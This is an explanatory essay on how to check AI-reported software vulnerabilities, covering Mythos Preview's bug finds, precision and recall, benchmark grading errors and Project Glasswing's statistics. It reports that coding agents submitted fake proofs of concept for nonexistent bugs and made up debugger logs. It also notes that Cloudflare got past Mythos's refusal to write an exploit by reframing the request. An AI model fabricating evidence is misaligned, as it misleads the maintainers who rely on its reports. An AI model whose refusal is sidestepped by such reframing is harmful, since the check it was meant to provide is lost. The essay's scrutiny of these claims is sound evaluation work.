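# Verifying the claims of AI systems that find flaws no human auditor could find

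## What does an AI claim when it reports a flaw that people missed?

People have always looked for mistakes in software, mathematical proofs and scientific papers by reading closely and testing patiently, and AI systems now do this too. Most of these systems are large language models, trained on vast amounts of text and code. An operator can give one a program or a conjecture and let it experiment for hours. The result is a *finding*, a specific claim that something is wrong or that a statement is true or false. A finding is only a *candidate* until somebody checks it.

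Some of the best-known findings come from computer security, where a *vulnerability* is a bug that lets someone do what the software's makers meant to prevent. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from general release because of its skill at attacking software. The same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described some of the bugs the model had found. They included a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security; a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a library that handles video for nearly every major service that shows it; and a 17-year-old bug in FreeBSD, another operating system.

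Somebody who read that code and saw nothing wrong should judge each part of such a report separately.

### Finding and checking

One way to find out whether 8051 is the product of two smaller numbers is to try dividing it by each prime in turn. The first 22 primes fail before 83 works. Someone who is given the factors 83 and 97 can skip that search and multiply them to confirm that they make 8051. This check works whether the factors came from a mathematician, a liar or a machine, because the product is *ground truth*, meaning a fact about whether the finding is right that doesn't depend on the opinion of whoever made it.

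If the number were 8053 and the claim were that it has no factors other than 1 and itself, no single multiplication could confirm it. Using the same plain method, the checker would have to try all 24 primes up to 89, which repeats the finder's whole job. Number theorists know faster ways to confirm that a number is prime, but software auditors mostly have no such shortcut for confirming that code has no bugs.

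Like the factors of 8051, the OpenBSD bug was much harder to find than it is to check. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for a total of a little under $20,000. The run that found the bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. To check the result, someone sends the right network traffic to a test machine and sees whether it crashes.

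### The claims inside one report

Only part of a typical report is that easy to check. On 19 March 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, emailed the FreeBSD project about a function that copies part of an incoming network message into a space of fixed size without checking that it fits. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src* reproduces the email. It contains at least five claims, some of them only implied:

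1. Certain messages overrun the space and crash the system.
2. This is a fault, and not something the makers intended.
3. It is serious.
4. It is new.
5. The proposed fix works.

One example is enough to prove the first claim. Carlini had reproduced the attack on a fresh machine, and FreeBSD's developers could do the same. The second claim needed little argument here, because nobody designs an operating system to let strangers crash it. But it is still a claim about what the makers wanted, which a crash alone can't show.

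*Severity* is how much harm a vulnerability could do, given what an attacker needs in order to use it. Both the model and FreeBSD's maintainers rated this one high. Carlini wrote that the attacker need not log in, though the machine must have loaded a non-standard module. Johnston (2026) agreed about the login in *rpcsec_gss*, the note that accompanies the repair. The problem description in FreeBSD's public notice refers to an attacker who need not authenticate, but the impact statement a few lines later refers to an "authenticated user". If one notice can be inconsistent about something so basic, assessors might also differ over the rest. A successful attack on a test machine does not show how many real machines run the module.

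One example can prove that a flaw causes a crash, but no example can prove that the flaw is new, and a single earlier one can refute it. In this case there is an earlier example, so the bug was new only to FreeBSD. Zero Day Initiative's *Multiple Kerberos Implementations Authentication Context Stack Overflow Vulnerability* (2007) describes a flaw that the company Tenable had found in MIT Kerberos, a system for logging in over a network, and prints the faulty line, which matches the FreeBSD line character for character. According to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), a hostile blog post, both lines descend from the same University of Michigan code, which MIT repaired in 2007 and FreeBSD imported unrepaired in 2008.

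Carlini proposed fixing the bug by making the space larger. FreeBSD's developers accepted that the bug was real but instead added a check on the message's length. Either fix might work. Claiming that a fix works means claiming that it stops every bad message, but a test can show only that it stops one.

Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of its findings records these matters separately. A finding counts as a true positive even if it duplicates a known bug or the maintainers decline to fix it. Each finding can have three severity ratings, from the model, an outside firm and the maintainer. In November 2026 Anthropic lowered three of the dashboard's totals, mainly because many of the findings it had reported turned out to be duplicates of its other findings.

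A report of a single bug doesn't claim that nothing else is wrong, but people are tempted to infer this when a scan ends. Like the claim that 8053 is prime, this is a claim that something doesn't exist, and it is often wrong. After a Mythos scan of curl, a very widely used tool for transferring data, found one minor vulnerability, the security company AISLE examined the same code and got six more entered in the public register, according to its founder, Stanislav Fort, who discloses his interest. OpenBSD had more bugs too. In October 2026 *$ cat bugs.txt*, the security group Calif's list of its own research, added an attack on a 37-year-old OpenBSD bug, ten years older than the one from April. Carlini and colleagues had never claimed to have found every bug in OpenBSD, and they called their published bugs a lower bound.

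### Precision and recall

A maintainer who receives hundreds of reports will want to know the AI system's *precision*, the share of reported flaws that are real, and its *recall*, the share of real flaws that it reports.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave six AI models the faulty FreeBSD function three times each and the repaired function three times each. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code and in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Of these 30 reports, 18 were correct, so precision was 60% and recall was 100%.

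The 60% precision would be much lower on real code, because half the code in the test was faulty and far less real code is. Suppose one function in a hundred were faulty and the models flagged faulty and good functions at the same rates as before. They would flag the faulty one and about 66 of the 99 good ones, so precision would fall to 1 in 67, or about 1.5%.

Recall has a different problem, which is that computing it requires a list of all the real flaws. Fort had one because he was testing with a bug he already knew about, but nobody has one for OpenBSD.

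The two numbers also tend to pull against each other. For Fort, in *System Over Model*, the next step was a scanner that puts each alarm through several rounds of sceptical review by the same cheap models. Three models appear in both of his tests. Between them they went from 4 false alarms in 9 runs to 1, and from 9 correct detections in 9 runs to 6. (The scanner also had to search a file of 1,653 lines and not a single function, so the review can't take all the credit or all the blame.)

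In their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie (2026) complained that Anthropic had shown the public "a highlight reel" without disclosing how often Mythos flagged sound code. Carlini and colleagues did report that they had met no false positives in FFmpeg, but there they had a tool that catches illegal uses of memory as they happen, and they could discard any finding that failed to trigger it. Schneier and Lie were asking about the output before any such filter. Both statements can be true, so a reader needs to know whether a precision figure was measured before or after filtering.

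### Could no human have found it?

People say this about the decades-old bugs, and they can mean at least three things by it.

The claim that people missed a flaw may mean that nobody *had* found it before, which seems true of the bugs in OpenBSD and FFmpeg. Niels Provos, who has hunted vulnerabilities for thirty years, recalls in *The day after the zero-days* (2026) that he wrote the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998, reviewed it, committed it and forgot about it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that automated tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. However, the public record shows only that nobody *reported* these bugs, since a criminal or a spy who found one would have kept quiet.

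Or they may mean that nobody would have paid to find them. The 2026 essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, by someone who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, attributes much of the world's security to "a scarcity of elite attention". Experts study browsers because they are worth breaking into, and leave routers and printers alone. The FreeBSD bug fits this explanation fairly well. It sat in an optional module, and when Fort showed the relevant function to eight small, cheap models, all eight saw the overflow, so the hard part was apparently looking there at all. The FFmpeg bug fits badly. Researchers have written papers on how to test media libraries like FFmpeg, so experts did look, and they missed the bug anyway. OpenBSD fits badly too, because it gets an unusual amount of scrutiny.

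The strongest meaning is that nobody *could* have found the flaws, and the evidence for that is poor. The FreeBSD evidence suggests that people could have, since Tenable found the same line in a sibling program in 2007. Carlini was uneasy about how plain the bug was. He told FreeBSD, "This feels like something that would have been caught," though he said he was 99% sure the bug was real.

The OpenBSD bug is the better candidate. The code compares the numbers on network packets by subtracting one from another. When two numbers are far enough apart, the subtraction wraps around and gives the wrong sign, so two conditions that should exclude each other both hold. Only one of Fort's eight small models recovered the full chain of reasoning, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that Fort's prompt told the models to consider wraparound. The same essay describes a test in which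 the security company Semgrep gave several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the right files and no hints. None of them found either the OpenBSD bug or the FreeBSD one. Provos, however, reproduced the OpenBSD find with three models other than Mythos, using a more elaborate system to direct them.

The bug was hard for the models of early 2026 to find, but that doesn't mean it was impossible for people. The published explanation takes about a page, a programmer can follow every step, and arithmetic that wraps around is one of the oldest sources of bugs. Nobody has published an experiment that paid several very good auditors to go through that code for as long as they liked, which would help show whether people could find the bug.

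Anthropic didn't claim the strongest meaning either. In April it said that AI models "can surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, though it has released newer models since. The best-known doubts about Mythos concern how it compares with other models, not with people. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) called it "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do, and Fort also compared it with other models. Schneier had already agreed in May, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, that models in general are getting really good at this. If anything, the doubters' case makes people look worse, because on their account even cheap models can find flaws that decades of human review missed.

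The claim that "no human could" do what an AI auditor did holds up when it is about speed. Fort's scanner went through roughly 35,000 files of FreeBSD code in ten hours, which is faster than any person can read. That doesn't show that any one of those files was too hard for a person to audit.

### The oversight problem

Most claims can't be checked as simply as a factorization, which anyone can confirm by multiplying the factors. Judging whether a flaw is serious, or whether an argument about the code is sound, takes much the same skill as finding the flaw, so a person who could not find it may also be unable to judge a report of it. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge unaided.

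The difficulty has already appeared in software, in the ordinary form of a shortage of people to judge reports. Filippo Valsorda, who once led the security team for the Go programming language, wrote in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that the bottleneck is no longer finding potential issues "but assessing which ones are real". Anthropic pays outside professionals to validate reports by hand before it sends them on, and Carlini and colleagues warned that they may eventually have to relax that rule.

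More staff would help with the volume, but less with telling false reports from true ones. Fort's models wrongly flagged the repaired FreeBSD function as vulnerable, on the grounds that a trick with signed integers (numbers that can be negative) would get past the new check. The number in question is unsigned, so the trick fails. The real bug in OpenBSD does rely on a trick with signed integers, so the two reports look much the same on paper. The person who has to tell them apart may be in the position of Provos, who had written the code and seen nothing wrong with it. Running the code can settle both of these cases, but no single run can show that a flaw is serious or that no others remain.

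## What does a working exploit prove?

A *proof of concept* is an input or program that demonstrates a claimed flaw when someone runs it, like the messages that crashed FreeBSD. An *exploit* also uses the flaw to gain something for an attacker, such as control of the machine. Other people can test the claim by running either one, even if they don't understand how the flaw was found.

### From a suspicion to a test

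Carlini and colleagues used a simple version of this procedure. They put a program and its source code in a container isolated from the internet and other systems, and asked Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code and forms a hypothesis, for example that the program never checks a certain length. It then runs the program to test the hypothesis. If nothing happens, it can add debugging output, revise the hypothesis and try again. It ends by reporting either that it found no bug or that it found one, with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce it. Another copy of the model then reads the report and judges whether the bug is real and interesting.

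The most important step in checking a claimed exploit is giving it to someone else to reproduce, because until then everything has happened in the model's own session. If that person follows the steps on a fresh machine and sees the same crash, they have confirmed that the crash is real.

*Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (Bourzikas, 2026) describes how Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, tried Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. In Cloudflare's experience, a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any. Findings hedged with "possibly", "potentially" or "could in theory" vastly outnumber the solid ones, and somebody has to spend time dismissing each hedged finding.

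Other models in the same set-up found a fair number of the same bugs, but they tended to stop after writing a thoughtful description. Mythos Preview wrote code to trigger the suspected bug, compiled it and ran it. If that failed, it studied the failure and tried again. Its findings had fewer hedges and clearer reproduction steps, so Cloudflare's staff could decide with less work whether to fix or dismiss them. Bourzikas gives no before-and-after counts, so it is hard to say how big the improvement was.

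### What a memory-error detector reports

Many of the easiest findings to check are memory errors. A program written in C or C++ can read or write outside the space set aside for its data, often with no visible effect. Sanitizers, like the one that filtered the FFmpeg findings, make these errors visible. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *CyberGym* that the compiler adds checks at risky points in the program, such as memory operations. If a check fails at runtime, the program deliberately crashes and prints a report.

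The report gives the type of error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, and the chain of function calls that led to it. For some errors, it also shows where the program reserved or released the memory, or where an uninitialized value came from.

Carlini and colleagues write that AddressSanitizer, one of these tools, "perfectly" separates real bugs from hallucinations, and all 112 bugs that they sent to Firefox from an earlier model turned out to be real. But the tool shows only that a forbidden memory access took place, not why it happened or how bad it is. In one Linux case they describe, people classified a bug as a bad *read* because a detector flagged only the first bad access. The program went on to write to the same forbidden place, which is usually worse.

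Cloudflare saw consistently more false positives in projects written in languages like C and C++. A model that only reads the code is therefore least reliable in these languages, and running the code would help most there because sanitizers work best for them.

### Microsoft's pipeline and the CyberGym benchmark

In May 2026 Microsoft announced a bug-finding system with the codename MDASH, which it said had helped its researchers find 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows. According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed*, the system has more than 100 specialised agents (AI models with a set role and tools), which run on several different models. They work in five stages:

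1. *Prepare.* The system indexes the code and studies past changes to it. From these it works out where an attacker could get data in, and drafts a threat model, an account of which attackers and attacks the software should withstand.
2. *Scan.* Auditor agents go through the code and put forward candidates, each with a hypothesis and some evidence.
3. *Validate.* Other agents argue for and against each candidate: could an attacker reach the flaw and make use of it?
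4. *Dedupe.* The system merges candidates that describe the same flaw.
5. *Prove.* Agents build inputs that should trigger the flaw and run them, if it is the kind of flaw that allows this. For C and C++ they can use AddressSanitizer.

The first four stages produce opinions, some of them probably very good, but only the fifth produces a proof that a sceptic can run. Microsoft describes a candidate without a proof as "an entry on a triage backlog", where triage means deciding whether a report is real, how serious it is and what to do about it. Producing a proof can require knowledge that has little to do with the flaw. To test candidates in the part of Windows that manages log files, Microsoft had to write a plug-in to construct such a file, because the general models lacked enough knowledge of the format.

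Microsoft's headline number was a score of 88.45% on CyberGym, about five points above the next entry. CyberGym is the benchmark that Wang and colleagues built from 1,507 old vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. All of them came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that bombards programs with random inputs. In the standard setting, level 1, an agent gets the source code from before the repair and a written description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. (Level 0 leaves out the description. Level 2 adds a report of the original crash, and level 3 adds the repair itself.)

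CyberGym therefore mainly measures whether a system can reproduce a flaw that somebody has already found and described, which is a different task from finding the FFmpeg bug with no hints. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that a human expert needs about five hours to reproduce such a flaw, and in 2025 the best systems they tested succeeded only about 20% of the time. The security company depthfirst argues in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that the level is now saturated, and that some of the remaining failures come from the test set-up rather than the agents.

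### A crash from the wrong bug

CyberGym's grader runs each input on two builds of the program, one from before the repair and one from after, and passes the input if it crashes only the earlier build. This is a controlled experiment. If the repair is the only difference between the builds, a crash that goes away after it came from the flaw it fixed. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that a passing input "accurately reproduces the specific vulnerability that the patch addresses".

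But the repair isn't always the only difference. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) took one complete run by GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and checked whether each passing input had triggered the right flaw. The model had passed 1,286 tasks, or 85.3%. In 89 of those, the crash came from another defect, and 10 more had no usable sanitizer report. Without those 99 tasks, the score falls to 78.8%.

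One of the 89 involved HarfBuzz, a library for laying out text. The target was a flaw in how the library reads one kind of font table. The model's input contained no such table and crashed a different part of the library. It passed because the later build also included an unrelated repair to that part. The test also wrongly rejected 20 inputs that triggered the right flaw, because they crashed both builds.

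These counts are estimates. Ding and Wu matched most of the crashes by comparing sanitizer reports automatically and had a language model judge nearly all the rest, but no human independently checked the verdicts. The agent was also not always at fault. In 110 tasks, the description and the repair both concerned a different flaw from the one that caused the original crash. Of the 70 inputs that passed on these tasks, 28 triggered another defect, perhaps because the agent had followed the description. The problem also occurred in 39 of the 1,052 passes (3.7%) on tasks where Ding and Wu found nothing wrong with the materials. Vals AI, which tests models on newer flaws, also compares two builds, but counts the result only when the comparison is valid.

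When the goal is to find bugs, it may not matter much which bug caused a crash, as long as it is real. Wang and colleagues' agents found about ten previously unknown vulnerabilities by accident while trying to reproduce old ones. But it matters a great deal when judging a report. If the crash came from a different flaw than the one described, a developer who fixes the described flaw will leave the actual cause in place.

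Whether a crash comes from the intended flaw also matters for reading scores. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* reports that a later version of MDASH scored 96.5% on CyberGym under the label "any crash", which means crashes from the wrong flaw count too. The earlier announcement had no such label. Microsoft credits the eight-point rise to improvements in the system, mainly in its first two stages, but if it counted more strictly the first time, some of the rise could come from the change in counting.

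### Fake proofs

Before AI systems commonly ran their own tests, some of them made up the results. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, dissected an example in a talk in October 2026 (Stenberg, 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*). The report attributed a crash to a function that doesn't exist. It included an invented session in a debugger, a tool for watching a program as it runs. The crash doesn't happen, and the processor values listed in the report were made up too.

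A language model can easily make up a believable debugger transcript, so a pasted log is very weak evidence. Stenberg says that today's tools do build reproducers and that the share of worthless reports has stayed low.

A model asked for a working proof of concept can produce a fake one. In *ANYPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave two ordinary coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, 192 bug reports, half of them false, about seven large programs, including Firefox, Chromium and OpenSSL. For each report, the agent had to produce a proof of concept or state that this was impossible. On the 96 false reports, Claude Code declined 4 times and Codex 14 times, and in every other case they submitted a supposed proof of a bug that didn't exist.

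Zhao and colleagues checked the proofs by hand. They rejected any that hit an unrelated error, any that needed an unrealistic set-up when the bug could be triggered through normal use, and any stand-alone program that merely imitated the software. An imitation could crash every time, on anyone's machine, without being evidence of a bug in Firefox, so repeating the result is only enough if the checker also confirms that the real software is running.

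Their remedy, AnyPoC, divides the work among agents that don't share a train of thought. An *analyzer* first compares the report with the source code and rejects it if the facts are wrong. A *generator* then builds the proof of concept, and has to run it again and save the output. Finally, a *checker*, which can't see the generator's reasoning, writes down what result would demonstrate the bug. It copies the files to a fresh workspace, runs them itself and believes only its own results. It also considers whether a real user or attacker could bring the situation about. (A further agent keeps notes on each project, so that later attempts needn't start from nothing.)

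The results for the same 192 reports were as follows:

| System | False reports rejected (of 96) | True reports with a valid proof (of 96) | True reports with an invalid proof | True reports rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4 | 43 | 51 | 2 |
| AnyPoC, same model | 82 | 62 | 6 | 28 |
| Codex | 14 | 47 | 40 | 9 |
| AnyPoC, same model | 92 | 61 | 2 | 33 |

Part of this test favoured AnyPoC, because it had already rejected half of the false reports during its own bug hunt and was likely to reject them again. The other half were reports by people that had been rejected in the projects' bug trackers, which makes for a fairer comparison. Of those 48 reports, the two versions of AnyPoC rejected 40 and 47, while Claude Code and Codex rejected 3 and 8, so AnyPoC's advantage in rejecting false reports is real. Its advantage in proving true ones is less certain. On the true reports that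 people had written, the Codex version of AnyPoC produced 26 valid proofs and plain Codex produced 24.

AnyPoC costs about twice as much per report as the plain agents, roughly $5 versus $2.40 for the Claude versions. But when Zhao and colleagues spent a similar amount running Claude Code twice, it produced 366 proofs for someone to inspect, compared with 82 from AnyPoC.

In the bug hunt, a simple AI reporter produced about 2,700 candidates, most of them noise. Three of the researchers used AnyPoC to narrow these down to 121 new bugs. Developers had confirmed 108 of them and fixed 92, and had adopted 46 of the proofs as regression tests, which projects run to check that a bug hasn't come back. Those 46 are probably the best evidence that the proofs were good, since a project has little reason to keep running a test that shows nothing.

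Even AnyPoC makes most of its rejections by reading code, without running anything. On average, it rejected 87 false reports, and its analyzer threw out 62.5 of them after studying the source code. A person can run the proof for an accepted report, but usually has only a model's reading of the code for a rejected one.

### Were the protections switched on?

A test can also make the attacker's task too easy. Firefox runs the code in web pages with an engine called SpiderMonkey, inside a sandbox that limits the damage if an attacker takes over that part of the browser. Anthropic took 50 known flaws in SpiderMonkey, already fixed in the next version of Firefox, and gave each model five attempts to exploit each one. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of its 250 attempts and got partial control in 29 more. The earlier model Opus 4.6 succeeded twice.

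In a footnote, Carlini and colleagues say the target was a test program imitating part of Firefox, without the browser's sandbox or other layers of defence. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* points out that Anthropic designed and ran the trials itself, and that nobody has independently replicated them.

The 181 successes are good evidence that Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.6 at this step of an attack. They don't show that a web page could have taken over the computer of someone using Firefox with its normal protections. Each flaw was also attempted five times, so the 181 successes could have come from as few as 37 of the 50 flaws.

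A system's defences can prevent a flaw from being exploited. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a number of memory flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, many of which an attacker could trigger remotely. Even after several thousand scans, it couldn't turn any of these into a working remote attack, because of the kernel's layers of defence. It did produce working attacks for someone who already had an account on the machine. Carlini and colleagues say they left every defence on for the exploits of new bugs that they describe. *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities, also includes common defences that an exploit has to overcome.

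People can make the opposite mistake and assume that a protection works when it doesn't. Carlini and colleagues might have concluded from reading the FreeBSD code that a standard defence would stop anyone from exploiting the overflow. The model's attempt showed that the defence didn't cover that function. An attempted exploit therefore tests the defences as well as the bug, provided the defences are present during the attempt.

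### Flaws that cause no crash

Some of the worst flaws never cause a crash. wolfSSL is a library that secures connections for billions of devices. When a device connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a file that identifies the site and carries a digital signature from an authority the device trusts. Mythos Preview found a way to forge certificates that wolfSSL would accept. The library ran normally while accepting them, so a sanitizer had no error to report.

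The reproduction steps in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* end with wolfSSL accepting a forged certificate, one that the trusted authority never signed. This demonstrates the flaw as clearly as a crash would, because a certificate checker is supposed to reject such certificates, and nobody has to ask the model whether accepting one is wrong. Anthropic explained that an attacker could use the flaw to run a fake bank website that would look legitimate.

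The public record does not include a reproducer, and anyone who needs one has to ask Anthropic. Most outsiders must therefore rely on the written steps and the maintainers' reaction, which was fairly convincing. The maintainers acknowledged the report on 26 March 2026, the day Anthropic sent it, rated the flaw critical and released a fix on 8 April. wolfSSL later wrote that Mythos's findings had led to eight entries in the public register of vulnerabilities, and that none of the other models it pays to test its code had found these flaws.

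The forgery was easy to judge because everyone agrees on the rule it broke. Carlini and colleagues use the term *logic bugs* for flaws like this, where the code does something its specification or security model doesn't allow. They concede that for logic bugs they lose the nearly perfect check that sanitizers provide. Someone has to say what the program should have done, and then find a way to observe that it didn't.

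Sometimes a simple measurement is enough to prove a bug exists. AnyPoC found a bug that made Firefox produce correct answers very slowly. AnyPoC proved this by timing two nearly identical loops, one of which took 165 milliseconds and the other 5.

Anthropic wrote up some flaws in wolfSSL before anyone had reproduced them by running the code. Its *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl* describes encryption that reuses a number it should use only once, and *ANT-2026-P23DVQM2 · wolfssl/wolfssl* describes a weakened check for tampering. Both list the method of discovery as "static analysis — not yet dynamically reproduced", which means the model had found the flaw by studying the code. The maintainers still rated the first flaw medium and fixed the second in their next release. An expert who knows the code can sometimes confirm a flaw just by reading it, but then everyone else has to trust the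 expert.

### When no exploit works

The two wolfSSL flaws also show why a missing exploit is weak evidence that a report is false. AnyPoC rejected 28 true reports in one version and 33 in the other, out of 96. The later version of MDASH failed 52 CyberGym tasks, 34 of them at the last stage, when it couldn't build a working proof. Some targets needed elaborate input files. In other cases, the system crashed its own copy of the program, but the crash didn't occur on the benchmark's copy. In another 10 tasks, the validating agents dismissed a real flaw as a false positive. One of these flaws was described so hypothetically that the validators couldn't see how it would happen. A newer model described the same flaw by naming the line of code responsible.

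A model may also refuse to write an exploit. At Cloudflare, Mythos Preview confirmed several serious memory bugs in one codebase and then refused to write a demonstration exploit. Cloudflare got a different answer when it framed the request another way.

A successful exploit is much stronger evidence. It shows that one build of a program, in one configuration, does something it must not do when given a certain input. This holds only if the checker runs the exploit on a clean copy of the real software and knows beforehand what result would count. To draw a conclusion about actual users, the checker must also show that the input could reach the program in normal use, and must run the test with the users' protections on. To show that the reported flaw causes a crash, the checker should fix only that flaw and see whether the crash goes away.

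Someone who could never have found the flaw can do most of this, with two exceptions. Isolating the repair takes a person who understands the code. Deciding what the program must not do is easy when the exploit produces a forged certificate, but it can be much harder for other software.

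## How accurate are AI vulnerability reports, and what do they miss?

Running an exploit on a clean machine is practical for one report but much harder for tens of thousands. The largest public record of attempts to do this at scale comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners use Claude models to search important software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic publishes running totals for the open-source part of the project. These totals are decent evidence about precision, at least for the findings that people have reviewed, but evidence about recall has to come almost entirely from elsewhere.

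### Project Glasswing from May to November

The May totals below are the ones that Help Net Security reported, and the November totals come from the public dashboard of Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Not reviewed | 21,119 | 31,590 |
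| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic sends a candidate finding to one of six outside security firms. The firm's staff reproduce the problem, decide whether it is a real bug and how severe, and write the report that goes to the maintainers. By 2 November the firms had rejected 367 findings. Anthropic acknowledges that a firm may sometimes confirm or reject a finding by mistake.

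The 94.2% includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, perhaps because the attack falls outside the project's threat model or because attackers can't normally reach the code. Anthropic counts these because the firms give their verdicts before the maintainers see the reports. The figure is a reasonable measure of how often Claude invents bugs, but a poor measure of how many new problems the maintainers learn about.

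In a smaller test, penetration testers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, assessed 97 findings that an early version of another Anthropic scanner had rated high or critical. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. Precision was 99% by the dashboard's definition, but 88% if only the findings worth disclosing count.

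The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers through this route. Some of the rest were duplicates, and others hadn't been reported because nobody had had time.

### Extrapolating to the other 31,590

The 94.2% isn't a reliable estimate for the unreviewed candidates, because Anthropic has the firms review the apparently serious findings first. If the firms had picked their 6,376 findings at random, we could estimate that about 29,800 of the unreviewed candidates are real, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points on the 94.2%.

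In May, Claude had rated 27% of all candidates as high or critical, but candidates with those ratings made up roughly 92% of the findings people had reviewed. The reviewed sample has since become somewhat broader. The November dashboard compares Claude's severity ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings, of which Claude had rated 77% high or critical and only 34 low.

The reviewed candidates alone put only loose bounds on the precision of the whole collection. It would be 16% if every unreviewed candidate were false and 99% if all of them were real.

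To narrow this range, we'd need to know whether Claude's less serious findings are also less reliable. They could be, because Anthropic counts any "crash or vulnerability hypothesis" as a candidate, so some candidates may not be backed by an actual crash, and a finding with a working exploit is more likely to get a high severity rating. But minor findings could also be more reliable, because they involve weaker claims. It is easier to be right that an odd file crashes a program than that the file lets a stranger take over the computer.

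Limited evidence suggests that AI reports of less serious flaws are at least as accurate as reports of serious ones. Anthropic wrote in May that 1,587 of 1,752 reviewed findings rated high or critical (91%) were valid. Subtracting these figures from the totals for all severities leaves about 148 less serious findings, of which 139 (94%) were valid. But this group is very small, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how it was chosen. The two sets of figures also may not match exactly, because Anthropic had assessed a few of the 1,752 itself.

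The curl project's experience is more worrying. In November Anthropic sent it 45 unreviewed findings, all but one of which Claude had rated low. The maintainers found a real problem in 41 of them but agreed that only five were vulnerabilities, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). Precision was therefore 91% if all real problems count, or 11% if only vulnerabilities do.

I suspect most of the 31,590 point to something wrong in the code, but I would not call them 30,000 vulnerabilities. Anthropic made a more careful projection in May, though its sample wasn't random either. The firms had confirmed 62.4% of the reviewed high and critical findings as high or critical. Anthropic applied that result only to other findings with the same ratings, and estimated that it would end up with nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities.

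Reviewing a random sample of 400 unreviewed candidates would resolve most of this uncertainty by estimating their precision to within about five percentage points. The firms reviewed more than 4,000 findings between May and November.

### VulnCheck's criticism

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has tracked Project Glasswing since April and thinks its results are poor. His main evidence in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is Anthropic's ledger, a public list of the findings that the company has reported or plans to report. On 2 November it had 7,349 entries. Garrity counted 217 that Anthropic had marked as fixed, 1,654 marked as duplicates and 419 withdrawn. Nearly all the others were with maintainers. He finds it odd that the true positive rate rose from 90.8% to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals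 accumulated.

Anthropic's definitions partly explain this oddity. Duplicates needn't lower the rate, because a bug that Claude finds twice is still a real bug. Withdrawals needn't lower it either. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry may be withdrawn because Anthropic retracted the finding, the project already knew about the bug, or somebody edited the entry's details, which creates a new entry and retires the old one. Some of the 419 could still be false alarms, but outsiders can't tell how many because the contents of entries withdrawn early are never disclosed.

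Garrity's point about duplicates does undermine the headline total, though. Anthropic describes its candidates as distinct, yet more than a fifth of the ledger's entries repeat other entries. If the unreviewed candidates repeat each other as often, Claude has found far fewer than 37,966 distinct candidates.

Some maintainers had to deal with these duplicates. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers who had asked for everything. After Anthropic stopped counting duplicates, the dashboard's figure for direct reports fell to 3,225. The drop is close to the number of duplicates in the ledger, so Anthropic had probably sent most of them directly to maintainers, without any firm checking them first.

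Poireault also describes the 5,276 entries that remain after removing duplicates and withdrawals as validated, unique vulnerabilities. This is too generous to Anthropic, because the ledger includes direct reports, which may contain false positives according to a warning on the dashboard.

The most confusing disagreement is about repairs. The dashboard lists 629 findings as "patched upstream", while Garrity lists 217 as "fixed". The dashboard counts every reported bug for which maintainers have released a fix. Garrity counted ledger entries, and Anthropic fills in the details of an entry only when its disclosure window closes, usually about 45 days after a patch comes out. The window gives maintainers time to write a fix and users time to install it. A recently patched bug can therefore be among the 629 while its ledger entry is still mostly blank.

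But the delay can't explain the whole gap. Garrity (2026) pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that in early September the dashboard already had 421 patched findings and the ledger only 202 fixed ones. Eight weeks later, the window should have closed for nearly all of those 421, but the ledger's count had risen by just 15. Anthropic may update the ledger late or use a stricter rule there. It had not replied to Poireault's request for comment when his article came out.

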